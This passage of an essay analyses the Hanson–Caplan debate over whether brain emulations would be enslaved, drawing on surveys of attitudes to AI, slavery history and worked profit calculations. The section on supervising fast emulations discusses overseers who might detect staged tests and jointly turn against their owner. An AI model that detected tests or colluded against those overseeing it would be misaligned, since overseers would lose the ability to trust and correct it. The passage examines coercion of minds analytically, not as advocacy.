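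The newest wave dates from November and December 2024. Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2026), in *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes*, compared a nationally representative sample of 1,099 adults with 1,510 people from Prolific, a website where researchers recruit paid participants. In the representative sample, 35% thought that sentient AIs were possible, 25% thought they were impossible and 40% were not sure. Only a quarter of Americans hold the view that Caplan expects nearly everyone to hold. An emulation's pleas or an owner's advertising might persuade those who are unsure.

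The Prolific volunteers expressed less moral concern for AIs than the other sample, averaging 2.51 against 2.94, and the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for demographics. Many experiments on attitudes to digital minds recruit from Prolific, so they may underestimate the public's concern. The volunteers were also much more likely to have talked with an AI (64% against 29%). This is some evidence against the idea that talking with AIs increases sympathy for them, although within the survey people with more exposure to AI tended to show more concern.

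The 2021 survey poses another difficulty for Hanson's theory. If people sympathize with whatever seems human, those who readily see human qualities in machines should care most about them. This tendency did predict concern, but less strongly and consistently than a belief that artificial beings can have spirits. Some sympathy for digital minds may therefore come from beliefs about souls, which an emulation could do little to change by being articulate.

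### Attitudes to uploading

People are much less supportive of creating emulations than of treating them well. *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* reports that 59% of Americans in 2023 opposed uploading human minds to computers. The survey used two versions of the question. One was a plain statement of support for people using future technology to upload their minds. The other included arguments for and against, such as a longer life free from disease and the fear that uploading would mean "we are no longer truly human".

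A person could oppose the technology and still want to protect anyone it created, just as someone who would ban human cloning might be appalled at the mistreatment of a cloned child. Polls on AI show this combination. In the 2024 wave, 66% of the representative sample supported a ban on developing sentient AI, and majorities in earlier waves opposed torturing it. Still, some people already fear that uploaded people would no longer be truly human, which is close to the belief that would let owners enslave them.

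People may also support uploading without sympathizing with emulations. Pauketat and colleagues mention psychological research in which Machiavellianism, a readiness to manipulate others for one's own ends, predicts support for the technology. Some supporters may picture themselves employing emulations rather than living for centuries as one.

### Would people act on what they say?

Caplan's best objection is that people give up nothing when they answer questions about remote possibilities. Nobody in the AIMS survey had to give up a cheap service or a share of profits to be kind, and the results support his objection to some extent. In 2021, people overwhelmingly opposed cruelty to sentient AIs but showed little willingness to join a demonstration against it, and only about a quarter agreed that the welfare of AIs is one of the most important social issues in the world. Pauketat and colleagues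 also warn that respondents may have agreed with statements out of politeness or given the answers that sounded most moral.

People might also treat emulations better than their stated views suggest. One of Caplan's critics on Econlib predicted that many people would call emulations mere programs in the abstract, then treat one as a human being after talking to it for a while. Another reader asked whether they would go as far as passing a law against forcing AIs to work. This question matters for emulations because people can treat someone well in person, as a polite customer treats a waiter, and still vote against laws that would help him.

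The surveys suggest that people can want AIs to be treated well and still think they should serve humans. In 2021, most Americans agreed that AIs should be subservient to humans. Support for banning the use of sentient AIs for labour without their consent was weaker than support for banning the development of such AIs, which stood at 58%. Pauketat and colleagues suggest that people may not think of consent as applying to AIs. Respondents also expected that humans would exploit sentient AIs for their labour if there were many of them in the future. In the 2023 survey, endorsing subservience was not clearly related to concern for how AIs are treated.

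A society with those attitudes might ban torturing emulations but still let their owners forbid them to leave. That would be virtual slavery with some limits on cruelty, which neither economist's position quite describes. Hanson's evidence is about reluctance to cause harm, but many people might not think it harmful to confine an emulation to useful work, particularly if it seemed cheerful. Caplan expects people to care about emulations hardly more than about game characters, but a public that insisted on decent treatment would care much more than that.

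Fear could make the public care less about how emulations are treated. In the 2023 survey, people who saw AIs as threatening tended to show less concern for how humans treat AIs. This is a correlation, so indifference might encourage fear, or something else might cause both. But emulations that could do most people's jobs would frighten many voters, and a vivid human personality might make them seem more dangerous as rivals.

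Caplan's objection to survey answers is weaker for voting. Hanson points out on Overcoming Bias that Caplan himself sees little difference between answering a survey and casting a vote. One vote almost never decides an election, so voting for what sounds right affects the voter hardly more than ticking a box on a survey. A shopper who says that emulations deserve freedom may keep buying what captive emulations make and still vote to free them. Caplan's counter-bet was on changes in the law, so the survey answers he dismissed are somewhat relevant to it. The answers so far would favour Caplan on the right to quit, where public support looks weakest, and Hanson on protection from cruelty.

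Owners of emulations would campaign as well as vote, and they would have more reason to spend money on the issue than people who mildly preferred that emulations be treated kindly. How hard the owners campaigned would depend on how much they would lose if their emulations could leave.

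## Would coercion make emulated workers more profitable?

An employer who could either hire an emulation or own one would compare the costs. Owning one saves the wage but not the upkeep, because hardware and electricity cost the same either way. Captives may also produce less than free workers, and somebody has to watch them. Coercion is the more profitable choice when

*wage − upkeep > lost output + cost of control*

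Suppose a free emulation produces $100 of output an hour and earns $60, from which it pays $10 for its own upkeep. Its employer keeps $40. If a captive produced only $70 an hour but cost $10 to run and $5 to guard, its owner would keep $55. A captive can therefore be less productive than a free worker and still be more profitable. Two of Caplan's readers argued about this on Econlib (2016). John Hare wrote that a man he employed on work release from prison was less productive then than when he later worked as a free man. Miguel Madeira replied that the loss of output matters only if it is bigger than the saving on wages.

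### Caplan's case for coercion

Caplan expects the saving to be large, since workers who cannot threaten to quit have little bargaining power. He also expects captive emulations to work hard. In July 2016, Caplan gave his reasons in five steps:

1. Most people would not see emulations as human, so the law would not protect them. (This is his claim about sympathy, which the polls support only in part.)
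2. Humans would decide which brains to copy and what circumstances the copies woke up in. Without moral or legal barriers, they would follow their own interests, and slavery would be one of their options.
3. The only selfish reason not to treat workers as slaves is imperfect information about their ability, especially if owners can select workers with docile personalities.
4. Cheap copying would provide excellent information. An employer could make a few dozen copies, give them life-or-death incentives and see what they achieved. The employer could then order all the other copies to perform as well or suffer horrible pain.
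5. Human control would last. Treating emulations better would cost more and more as their economy grew, and workers bred for docility, like farm animals, would be unlikely to organise a revolt.

Caplan concludes that a "large majority" of emulations would effectively be slaves "with little human personality". He denies Hanson's accusation that he said this about all emulations, so a minority of free emulations would not prove him wrong.

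Threats work badly when an owner doesn't know what workers can do. Suppose one clerk can check 100 invoices an hour and another only 60, but their owner can't tell which is which. If the owner sets a quota of 100, the slower clerk will be punished for missing a target they can't reach. If the quota is 60, the faster clerk can work below capacity. Paying for each invoice would get more out of both. In an earlier Econlib post, Caplan gave the example of an owner who threatens to execute everyone below the 90th percentile and so has to kill 90% of the workers. An owner who had tested copies of each clerk could set the right quota for each and would seldom have to carry out the threat.

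### Hanson's four arrangements

Hanson had made his own case about two weeks before Caplan listed these steps, in Overcoming Bias' *The Future of Slavery*. Caplan had told him to read the economic literature on slavery, and this was his summary of it. He treats control over a person's pain, actions and income as separate property rights. Someone else owns all of a slave's rights, but the owner can use them in different ways or hand some of them back. Hanson describes four arrangements:

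| Arrangement | What the owner does | What the worker controls | Typical cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full control | Orders specific tasks and often threatens or inflicts pain | Very little | Rowing a galley, digging silver, picking cotton |
| Mixed control | Sets the job but rarely uses pain | Many details of the work, and some income or status | Domestic service, jobs that need judgement |
| Debt | Collects a fixed payment or a share of income | Job, home and remaining income | Many slaves in southern American cities |
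| Ransom | Sells the rights back to the worker or the worker's associates | Everything, though often with a debt to whoever paid | Slaves who bought their freedom |

Full control suits simple work that workers dislike and an overseer can easily check. It suits complex work badly, because the owner cannot specify every action in advance and depends on the worker's attention, initiative and goodwill. A resentful worker in a responsible job can also do a lot of damage. Hanson expects emulations to do mostly complex work, so he expects full control to be rare even if it were legal. He admits that it would suit some jobs, and that emulated workers would be easier to monitor and keep from escaping.

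Hanson also answers the point that poor workers can be profitable. In the example above, a free emulation produces $90 an hour more than it costs to run, while a captive earns its owner $55. The captive could offer its owner $70 an hour for its freedom, and both would gain. Hanson therefore cares most about which arrangement produces most. Where slavery lasted a long time without turning into debt or ransom, he infers that it was sometimes more productive, at least if one ignores the harm to everyone else.

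Such a bargain requires the owner to trust that the emulation will keep paying, and the emulation to trust that the owner won't keep it captive after taking the money. A court could enforce the deal only if the law allowed emulations to make contracts, which Caplan does not expect.

A reader called Hesse Kassel argued on Econlib that captives should produce at least as much as free workers, because a slave owner can offer every reward that an ordinary employer can and make threats as well. But a worker who cannot sue has less reason to trust a promised reward, and an emulation would have even less, since its owner could reset it to a moment before the promise. Owners who wanted to be believed would have to give up some of their power to gain a reputation for keeping promises.

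Even if Hanson is right that full control would be rare, many emulations could still be in virtual slavery. An emulation under mixed control might choose its own working methods and never suffer pain, but be unable to leave. Debt can also be coercive. Hanson says that about 0.3% of the world's people are slaves today, mostly in debt bondage.

He overlooks this gap when he argues on Overcoming Bias that slaves in complex jobs would not have earned their owners much more under harsher treatment, and that modern workers would therefore not earn much more as slaves. The conclusion doesn't follow, because an owner who found it profitable to treat a skilled carpenter well still owned the carpenter.

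### Checking Hanson's history

Some of Hanson's history is wrong. Within days, the economic historian Bradley Hansen corrected several of his claims in *Robin Hanson on Slavery* (2016). Hanson had written that slaves made up about 10% of the population of the American South, when the figure was 25% in Tennessee and 57% in South Carolina. Hanson used the rarity of slavery as evidence against Caplan, but slaves could become a majority where the main crops suited forced labour, as in South Carolina.

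Hansen also objected that historians do not regard indentured servants, who were bound to a master for a fixed number of years, as slaves. And he disputed Hanson's suggestion that failures in credit markets might explain why American slaves did not become debtors, since the South had well-developed markets for financing slave purchases. This objection is weaker, because those markets helped people buy slaves, which doesn't show that slaves could borrow to buy themselves. Hanson had also said that a more likely explanation was that full control was especially productive on plantations.

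The best-known support for that explanation is *Time on the Cross* (1974), where the economists Robert Fogel and Stanley Engerman argued that slave labour was more efficient than free labour. A reviewer in The New York Review of Books thought this rested on a dubious inference. One problem is that measures of efficiency based on the value of a crop rise with the price of cotton, even if nobody works any better. Fogel later retreated from some of the book's claims, but he still held that slavery was efficient.

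Fogel and Engerman also thought that masters relied heavily on rewards, but their critics' objections to this claim were stronger. The labour historian Herbert Gutman (2003), in *Slavery and the Numbers Game*, attacked their view that slavery succeeded largely because slaves cooperated willingly. According to Kirkus Reviews' *Reckoning with Slavery*, another group of critics found arithmetic mistakes that mostly made slavery look kinder than it was. They also objected that Fogel and Engerman had inferred that masters were kind because kindness would have been profitable. Hanson's forecast for emulations is open to the same objection, because owners do not always do what would earn them most.

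One of these disputes concerned the diary of Bennet Barrow, a large slaveholder who recorded his whippings. Minding the Campus' *Slavery Revisited* (2024) recounts that Fogel and Engerman counted 0.7 whippings per slave per year and called brutal treatment relatively rare, while critics found 1.1. Neither average measures how much fear the whippings caused. On a plantation with 100 slaves, 0.7 whippings per slave per year would mean a whipping about every five days, and the other slaves would see or hear about it. If threats work, owners rarely need to carry them out, so even a very low rate would be compatible with Caplan's view that fear made people work.

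Slave owners' cruelty doesn't prove that fear was profitable. After reading a collection of their advice to each other, Hanson suggested on Overcoming Bias that dominant groups often make rules to display their dominance. Some masters may have used the whip because they enjoyed power, and accepted lower profits.

### Effort and care

In *Slavery and Supervision in Comparative Perspective*, Stefano Fenoaltea (1984) argues that pain works better for jobs that mainly need effort, such as carrying ore, than for jobs that mainly need care, such as pruning vines. Close supervision and pain can get effort out of people who hate their work, but they do much less to make people careful, because an overseer may not notice careless work until months later. Fear and anger may also spoil concentration. Fenoaltea cites psychological research which found that anger improves physical but not mental performance.

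This explains differences within a single workplace. At the silver mines of Potosí, in what is now Bolivia, forced labourers carried and ground the ore, while the skilled men who cut it from the rock face were free. Ironworks in Maryland and Virginia seem to have preferred incentive payments to the whip, but mines did not. Even the galley, one of Hanson's examples of full control, partly fits the pattern, because the best oar arrangement needed skilled rowers.

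The amount of damage that a worker could do mattered too. Fenoaltea estimates that each slave in the American South worked with about $200 of property that carelessness or malice could easily ruin, a quarter of the price of an average slave. On a Roman vineyard, the vines and other improvements in one slave's care had cost about five times as much as the slave. The Roman farming writer Columella advised landowners to find overseers who could manage without cruelty, and to send slaves to the infirmary even if they were only pretending to be ill. An emulated engineer with access to a company's systems could do far more damage than a slave in a Roman vineyard.

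Emulations would weaken one of Fenoaltea's points, however. He suggests that Roman landowners may have hired outside gangs for heavy digging because they would have lost their own slaves' goodwill by driving them with pain. An emulation's owner could use pain and then reset the worker, who would bear no grudge. But the worker would lose any skills gained since the last save, so resets would suit short, self-contained tasks much better than jobs in which experience matters.

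### Did masters use rewards because they lacked information?

Giuseppe Dari-Mattiacci's *Slavery and information* (2013) tests a theory that resembles Caplan's. In his model, a master who cannot tell how well a slave is working has to offer rewards, including freedom. Evidence from Rome and the Atlantic world fits the model, since slaves were more likely to gain their freedom if their jobs gave them information that their masters lacked. An earlier draft, *Slavery and Freedom*, notes that Roman masters usually enforced simple physical tasks with punishment but rewarded tasks that needed thought and initiative.

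The most famous apparent exception fits this pattern. Economists used to cite a Mississippi planter who let his field slaves buy their freedom in instalments. Fenoaltea traced the story to John McDonogh, who actually ran a brickyard and building business, and whose slaves were "excellent mechanics". McDonogh also refused $5,000 for a slave who could have bought his own freedom for $600, which looks more like charity than profit-seeking.

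These findings support Hanson's claim that complex work went with milder treatment, but they also support Caplan's explanation that masters offered rewards because they lacked information. If Caplan is right, owners who could get that information by testing copies of emulated workers might stop offering rewards.

Tests would work well for tasks that stay the same. If twenty copies of a translator can each translate 3,000 pages a month to a high standard, an owner can reasonably demand the same from the next thousand. But the owner would learn less from testing a worker who spends a year looking for a new drug, because if the worker finds nothing, there may have been nothing to find. The owner could give several copies the same problem and compare them, but this would cost several times as much. Identical minds in identical situations might also slack in the same way without conspiring, and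 the owner would then learn nothing from comparing them.

The tests might also support Hanson's view. An owner who can make a few dozen copies can threaten half of them, treat the other half well and see which group does better. Caplan describes only the threatened group. If fear makes people worse at a job, the threatened copies would perform below the worker's ability, and profit-seeking owners would discover this quickly. Owners would therefore learn from such tests the most profitable way to treat each worker in each job, but the ability to test is not a reason to expect that torture would be most profitable.

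Hanson pointed out to a reader on Econlib that people in many jobs gradually learn about their customers, tools and suppliers, which makes them more valuable. In a mathematical model by the economists Acemoglu and Wolitzky, coercion is more viable in industries where workers don't need to invest in a particular working relationship. A captive has little reason to spend years learning one client's habits if the owner will take all the gains.

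### Stalin's scientists

In *The Age of Em*, Hanson argued that employers in advanced industries hardly ever use pain today, which suggests that it is a poor motivator. Caplan replied on Econlib that free workers would quit if their employers hurt them. He is right that this makes modern offices weak evidence about what would motivate people who cannot leave. Hanson then cited research in which threats of pain were useful only for routine physical work, and Caplan answered that this research was also mostly about people who can quit.

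Caplan's example of productive coercion is the Soviet nuclear programme. He says that Stalin's top scientists expected execution if they failed, couldn't flee, and so "worked like dogs" and reached their goal rapidly. Hanson replied that Soviet and Nazi slaves were generally not very productive. Caplan agreed but attributed this to the camps' purpose, which he thinks was to crush enemies rather than produce things. The distinction is fair, but the nuclear programme remains his only successful case.

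That case is also less clear than he suggests. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after Stalin made the project urgent. The American project, whose scientists were free to resign, had taken about three years, and Soviet scientists had American designs that spies had stolen. The comparison doesn't show that fear slowed the Soviet scientists down, because their country was poorer and recovering from the war. It also doesn't show how much the threats contributed, because many of the scientists wanted to protect their country from an American monopoly on the bomb, and Stalin gave the successful ones money, cars and country houses.

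The example refutes the strongest version of Hanson's view, that frightened people cannot do difficult intellectual work. But threats were unusually effective in this case because everyone knew what success would look like, since the bomb would either explode or not, and that it was possible, since the Americans had already done it. A ruler who threatens scientists for failing to make an unspecified discovery has no such standard to judge them by.

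### Would docile people do good work?

Caplan argues that employers could select for docility as well as use fear. Hanson's book says that employers would copy only a small number of carefully chosen people, and Caplan asks why those wouldn't be the most "robot-like" humans, humble workaholics who serve without complaint. He thinks docile slaves are more profitable because their owners spend less on frightening them, and he points out that slaveholders sent rebellious slaves to "breakers" for the same reason.

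Hanson's Overcoming Bias post *Caplan Audits Age of Em* describes how Caplan checked claims from five random pages of Hanson's book, *The Age of Em*, and called the book 80% wrong. Many of Caplan's objections assumed that emulations would never disagree with each other, make excuses or form groups without orders. Hanson replied that the best evidence is the most productive people alive today, who are nothing like this. He asked Caplan to name any who are. MikeP, an Econlib reader, agreed that people would copy the best minds, not the most robot-like ones.

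Personality researchers group docility with passivity, which tends to go with anxiety, agreeableness and a lack of openness to new ideas. Hanson thinks that only agreeableness, among these traits, makes people more productive in most jobs. He found no direct data on what slave buyers paid for docility, but buyers in the American South paid more for slaves whose sellers guaranteed that they wouldn't run away. They also paid less for slaves whose owners had chosen to sell them than for those whose owners had been forced to, perhaps because the buyers suspected a hidden fault. Both facts suggest that buyers cared about obedience, though not necessarily above everything else.

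On Overcoming Bias, Hanson presents docility as a dilemma for Caplan. Owners would prioritize docility only if rebellion were frequent and costly, but if they prevented rebellion by choosing extremely docile workers, they would lose creativity and initiative. Either problem would be a disadvantage of slavery. The argument assumes that owners couldn't find workers who were both docile and brilliant.

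Suppose an owner wants somebody in the top 0.1% for both docility and some valuable skill. If the two traits were unrelated, about 8,000 of the world's 8 billion people would qualify. If they had a moderate negative correlation of -0.3, about 70 would qualify, assuming that both traits follow a bell curve. Even 70 would be plenty, because an owner needs only one suitable person for each kind of job. Hanson's evidence about typical docile people therefore doesn't refute Caplan, whose argument requires only rare exceptions.

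But an owner can choose only among people whose brains have been scanned. Of a million volunteers, only one on average would qualify if the traits were unrelated, and probably none would if the traits were negatively correlated. Some combinations of traits may not exist in anyone. For example, a person who never questions instructions may be unable to do a job that consists of noticing when the instructions are wrong.

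Extreme docility would also make coercion less useful, because an owner gains little by threatening a worker who would serve loyally anyway. Caplan's two methods, pain and selection, are therefore partly alternatives, since an owner who can select willing workers has less need to hurt unwilling ones. In Overcoming Bias' *Caplan Debate Status*, Hanson says Caplan expects competition to turn everyone into "docile inhuman slaves" unless moral feelings prevent it. Successful selection might instead produce workers who keep much of their personality and want to work. Whether they would count as slaves is a separate question.

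### Supervising workers who think 1,000 times faster

Peter McCluskey, commenting on Caplan's July post, raised the problem of workers who think much faster than their owners, which past slaveholders never faced. Wescott, in a profile of Hanson, describes emulations that process information 1,000 times as fast as humans. At that speed, an owner who checked on workers once a day would leave them alone for about 2.7 years of their own time. McCluskey estimated three or four years and compared the workers to sailors on the longest voyages of a few centuries ago. He argued that slavery didn't usually work well under such conditions, and that Caplan's claim of excellent information is plausible only if the work stays much the same for years.

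McCluskey thought top managers might do millennia of work between checks. At 1,000 times human speed, a millennium of work would take a calendar year, so he must have been imagining much faster managers or very infrequent checks. Still, a company that waited for a human to approve its decisions would react much more slowly than its competitors.

The owner could slow the workers down or pause them overnight, but would then lose much of the benefit of speed. It would be better to use emulated overseers who ran as fast as the workers. They could watch the work as it happened or read complete records of it afterwards. Having one overseer per worker, watching all the time, would roughly double the cost of hardware. Checking each worker without warning for one hour in twenty would add only about 5%. Occasional checks might be enough if the punishments were terrible enough, though an overseer's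 mistakes would also be terrible. The less an emulation earned above its upkeep, the less its owner could afford to spend on watching it.

But the overseers would also be fast workers in complex jobs, so somebody would have to supervise them. More emulated overseers could do it, but the human at the top of the chain would still look in only once every 2.7 years of the overseers' time. The owner could test copies of a candidate in hundreds of staged situations before trusting one. But a good overseer might work out which situations were tests, and if every overseer were a copy of the same person, they might all turn against the owner for the same reason.

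McCluskey also expected emulated managers to feel empathy for emulated workers, as human managers do for their staff. He asked what reason an emulation would have to care about its own future if it thought emulations had no real experiences. An emulated overseer would therefore find it hard to share Caplan's view that nobody is being hurt. But people can know that others suffer and still mistreat them. Roman landowners put slaves in charge of other slaves, and an owner of emulations could select overseers who lack sympathy.

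Emulated overseers could therefore keep up with ordinary emulated workers, but the human owner would still have trouble keeping up with the top overseers. The owner would need their loyalty and would have to give them something worth protecting, such as money, status or eventual freedom. A large majority of emulations could still be captives, as Caplan predicts, but their immediate masters would be other emulations, who obeyed humans partly because of these rewards.

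### Which jobs would suit coercion?

Caplan's argument fits jobs that an owner can divide into repeated tasks, test on copies and check cheaply. Transcribing recordings or checking documents for errors might qualify. But ordinary software can also do many of these jobs. One reader on Econlib asked whether anybody would use an emulation of the world's best taxi driver to run a driverless car. Owners would need emulations mainly for work that simpler programs couldn't do as cheaply or at all, and much of that work might be hard to check.

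Unpleasant jobs could be an important exception. Fogel and Engerman thought slavery had its greatest advantage in gang labour on plantations partly because people disliked that work so much. Free workers would have demanded high wages to do it, and slaves could not. For emulations, the equivalent might be serving as subjects in painful experiments. An experimenter might need an entire human mind, be able to check the results easily and find almost no volunteers. Coercion would then save a great deal of money, and the subject's creativity would hardly matter.

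Hanson's argument fits work such as research, negotiation and management, in which a good worker notices things to do that the owner would not have thought of. Many jobs would combine this kind of work with tasks that are easy to measure. Automated tests can catch many of a programmer's mistakes but may miss a clumsy design that causes trouble years later. An owner might confine the programmer, set quotas for the parts that are easy to measure and offer rewards for the rest.

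The economists' dispute depends most on Caplan's claim that copying would give owners excellent information. If owners knew how well each worker could do a job, they could demand nearly that much, and rewards would have little advantage over threats unless fear itself made the work worse. If they didn't know, they would have to give workers some discretion and a reason to use it well. Tests on copies would probably give owners that information for repetitive work but not for long, original projects.

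Even poorly informed owners might reward their emulations generously but forbid them to leave. How much they gained from the ban would depend on what a free emulation could earn, which would depend on how many others were available to do the same work.

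## How does cheap copying change the incentive to enslave?

### How copying lowers wages

Workers can ask for high pay when employers would struggle to find anyone else as good. Copying would take that advantage away from emulations. In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson (1994) imagines someone offering to pay for a copy of an emulated contract lawyer. The copy would start with no possessions and have to earn its living in the same trade. The lawyer might agree if she thought the copy would find its life worth living, even if it had to borrow money to buy its hardware. As long as lawyers earn enough to repay such loans and live on the rest, more copies are worth making, and each one adds to the competition. She stops agreeing only when pay has fallen to the lowest income she would accept for a copy.

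Even if most lawyers turned such offers down, a few who accepted could supply the whole market, so wages would fall to about the lowest that any capable lawyer would accept. Many other lawyers would lose their jobs, and copies of one person would make up a large share of the profession. Scott Alexander gives a simpler example in Slate Star Codex's *Book Review*, where a company that needs a thousand programmers finds one excellent programmer and copies her a thousand times.

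In an interview with Gizmodo, Hanson broke down the wage for each type of job into three parts:

*wage = hardware + (training ÷ number of trained copies) + extra pay needed to attract a second competitor*

If training an emulated tax lawyer costs $100,000, each of ten copies has to earn back $10,000, but each of a million copies has to earn back only ten cents. A trained emulation with no rival could charge far more than it costs to run. Once rivals exist and copies are numerous, its pay falls to little more than the cost of its hardware. In a passage that Caplan quotes on Econlib, Hanson calls this outcome Malthusian, after Thomas Malthus, who argued in 1798 that wages fall to near subsistence when population can grow faster than output.

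In another Econlib post, Caplan agreed almost entirely with Hanson that intelligent machines would vastly outnumber humans and earn only subsistence wages. That makes his forecast of slavery harder to defend, because someone who takes a worker's wages gains very little if they barely cover the worker's upkeep.

### Why slavery needs scarce workers

The economist Evsey Domar made this point about human slaves and serfs in *The Causes of Slavery* (1969). He starts with Russia, where peasants were free before 1550 and serfs a hundred years later. The government was fighting long wars and couldn't pay its soldiers out of taxes, so it gave them land to live off. But land was plentiful, and peasants were leaving for newly conquered territory along the Volga. Landowners had to outbid each other for workers, and an estate without peasants earned nothing. The government gradually took away the peasants'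 right to move. After that, a landowner could keep nearly everything his peasants produced beyond what they needed to survive.

Domar concluded that free land, free peasants and landowners who do no work can never all exist together, though any two can. He assumed that a profit-seeking owner would weigh the wages he saved against the output he lost, as an owner of emulations would. When population grows until free workers earn only subsistence, a free worker costs hardly more than a slave and is probably less trouble. Domar wrote that owning people then becomes pointless, and slaves "become free provided they stay poor".

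The price of slaves shows how far a society is from that point. Caplan explains in lecture notes, quoted by a reader on Econlib (2012), that slaves had a price because the owner kept the difference between the market wage and the cost of upkeep. Domar argued that buyers paid for this difference in advance, and so earned little more than the going interest rate. The lasting gains went to people who bred slaves, because humans reproduce too slowly to meet demand.

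Copying would remove that limit. If an owner could make a thousand captives in an afternoon, captives would soon sell for about what it cost to copy them. Slaveholders could therefore drive the value of an hour's work down to the cost of upkeep, even if no free emulation agreed to be copied. Hanson notes on Overcoming Bias that copies of a single productive slave could fill a whole slave sector, and he infers that the supply of slaves would matter much less than it did in the past.

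Domar acknowledged that some cases didn't fit his theory. The American North had plenty of land but used few slaves. Labour in England became much scarcer after the Black Death, yet serfdom did not return. He suggested that English landowners were divided, since those who had lost most of their peasants wanted other people's peasants to be free to move. Klein and Ogilvie (2018) tested his theory on serfdom in Bohemia and found that economic fundamentals helped shape it, though politics could also affect coercion. Scarce labour gives employers a motive for coercion, but they also need a government that will return runaways, or at least ignore them. Domar also thought slavery might persist when wages were at subsistence level, because owners valued the prestige or found slaves more reliable than hired men.

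### How scarcity can also protect workers

*The Economics of Labor Coercion* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2011) offers a model that could explain why scarce labour led to serfdom in some places and freedom in others. In the model, an employer spends money on "guns", meaning guards, confiscated papers, friendly courts and anything else that makes refusing the job worse for a worker. The worker either accepts the terms or escapes. A worker who accepts then chooses how hard to work. Harder work makes success more likely, and the employer pays for success and punishes failure.

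Guns save the employer money by letting them offer a smaller reward for success. People who work harder succeed and collect the reward more often, so guns save the most when the employer wants a lot of effort. In the model, coercion and effort therefore rise together. Coercion always leaves workers worse off, and they lose more than employers gain.

A shortage of workers affects coercion in two opposite ways. It raises the price of what workers produce, which makes their effort more valuable and encourages coercion, as Domar thought. It also raises what a runaway can earn elsewhere. Employers then have to offer more to keep their workers, so they settle for less effort and use less coercion. A shortage increases coercion only if the first effect is larger. Acemoglu and Wolitzky suggest that peasants in western Europe gained better alternatives after the Black Death, partly in the cities.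 In eastern Europe, where serfdom spread as population fell, they think the main change was probably a rise in the price of farm produce.

Mass copying would reverse both effects. An emulation's work would be worth less to a captor, but freedom would also pay less. How much an escape is worth in the model depends on *γ*, the chance that a runaway ends up with another coercive employer:

*value of escaping = free wage − [γ ÷ (1 − γ)] × average level of coercion*

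The formula subtracts the average level of coercion once if half of all runaways fall into another captor's hands, and nine times if nine in ten do. An emulation can run only on somebody's machine, so this share, *γ*, could be very high in a country that treated emulations as property. The first emulations there would be scarce and valuable but have nowhere to escape to. In a country that protected runaways, their scarcity would bring them excellent offers from other employers.

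However, the model leaves out the worker's upkeep, which changes the result for emulations. In the model, an employer can gain by pushing pay towards zero. But an emulation stops running if nobody pays for its hardware, so free emulations earning subsistence wages already receive the least that anyone could spend on them. An owner could gain from enslaving them only by getting more work out of the same hardware.

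### A worked example

The figures below are an illustration, not a forecast. They assume that employers compete for free workers until the wage equals the value of the work, so an employer makes no profit on free emulations. In the early case, emulations are few and an hour of a free emulation's work is worth $50. In the two later cases, copying has lowered that value to a tenth of a cent above the running cost.

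| For each hour of work | Early, captives produce 20% less | After mass copying, captives produce 1% less | After mass copying, captives produce 5% more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of a free emulation's work | $50 | $1.001 | $1.001 |
| Value of a captive's work | $40 | $0.991 | $1.051 |
| Running cost | $1 | $1 | $1 |
| Guarding | $0.50 | $0.005 | $0.005 |
| Slaveholder's gain or loss | **+$38.50** | **−$0.014** | **+$0.046** |

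Early on, the slaveholder makes $38.50 an hour from a resentful worker who produces 20% less than a free one, and would still break even if the worker produced 97% less. At this stage, whether fear improves or harms the work hardly affects whether slavery is profitable.

After mass copying, the incentive to enslave depends most on how coercion affects output. If coercion lowers output by 1%, a slaveholder loses about 1.4 cents an hour compared with hiring free workers. If it raises output by 5%, the slaveholder gains about 4.6 cents an hour. With these costs, slavery becomes more profitable than hiring once captives produce about 0.4% more than free workers.

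Competition would make even a gain of 4.6 cents decisive. A slaveholder spends $1.005 to get 5% more work than a free emulation does in an hour. Rival slaveholders could therefore charge about 96 cents for the work a free emulation does in an hour and still cover their costs. Free emulations would have to match that price, which is less than the $1 they need to keep running, so captives would replace them. If coercion instead lowered output by 1%, free emulations would undercut the slaveholders.

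Since Caplan accepts that emulations would earn subsistence wages, his forecast depends almost entirely on his claim that threats would make them perform at their full potential. The evidence about effort and care makes that claim most plausible for repetitive work that an owner can easily check. Even for such work, owners might gain little from coercion. They could abolish leisure, but the free emulations in *The Age of Em* earn so little that they already work most of the time.

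If guarding cost five cents an hour instead of half a cent, the gain in the last column would fall from 4.6 cents to a tenth of a cent. One of Hanson's readers on Overcoming Bias suggested that an owner could avoid this expense by training one emulation in a brutally punishing environment, copying the frightened result and merely pretending that the punishments would continue. The cost of terrorising one worker, divided among a million copies, would be close to zero per copy.

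The same reader thought customers could weaken the incentive to enslave. If work by free emulations cost $101 and the same work by captives cost $100, even a slight preference for free labour would ruin the slaveholder. A small tax on captive labour would do the same. Neither would matter much in the early case, when the slaveholder's margin is enormous.

### How near is "near subsistence"?

The later columns are based on wages falling almost exactly to the running cost, which Hanson may not expect. A reviewer of his book, writing on Bayesian Investor, asks whether he means 50% above subsistence or 1%, and thinks he hints at 50%. At 50%, a free emulation's hour would be worth $1.50. A slaveholder who lost 1% of output and spent half a cent on guarding would then make 48 cents an hour, and could lose a third of the output before slavery became unprofitable. Workers would be very poor at either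 wage, but at 1% above subsistence they would hardly be worth enslaving.

If slavery were legal and copying unrestricted, slaveholders would keep adding captives until wages fell to the cost of upkeep. Wages could stay above that level only if something limited the number of workers who can do the job.

### What would bring the incentive back

Governments might create such a limit to protect emulations from poverty. In Overcoming Bias' *Min Em Wage Enslaves?*, Hanson warns that this could instead encourage slavery. He quotes the economist Paul Krugman, whose explanation of Russian serfdom is much like Domar's, and applies it to emulations. If an emulation costs $10 a year to create but the market wage is $100, many people will be tempted to copy emulations against their will and make them work in secret. Hanson thinks it would be safer to let wages fall close to subsistence.

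Hanson had argued about such laws online in 2006 with the bioethicist James Hughes, who had called Hanson's 1994 scenario a "dismal, elitist utopia". Hughes favoured controls on how many copies people could make, and suggested a law reserving at least 30% of every emulation's processing time for unpaid personal enrichment. Hanson replied with the case of John Smith, who needs 10,000 employees in a world where the hardware for each emulation costs $1 a year and the legal wage is $100 a year. Obeying the law would cost Smith $1 million a year, while secretly running 10,000 copies of himself would cost $10,000 plus the cost of hiding the computers.

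Smith's copies presumably share his plans and wouldn't complain, so the example is mainly about evading a wage law. But a kidnapper with a stranger's stolen file would save just as much. Hanson doubted that regulation could raise wages to more than ten times their unregulated level. He thought governments might have to inspect every computer that could run an emulation and stop any country from becoming a "free wage zone". Hughes agreed that this would require global governance, but he didn't think that was a reason to give up. He said that employers already evade minimum wage laws and that the remedy is better enforcement.

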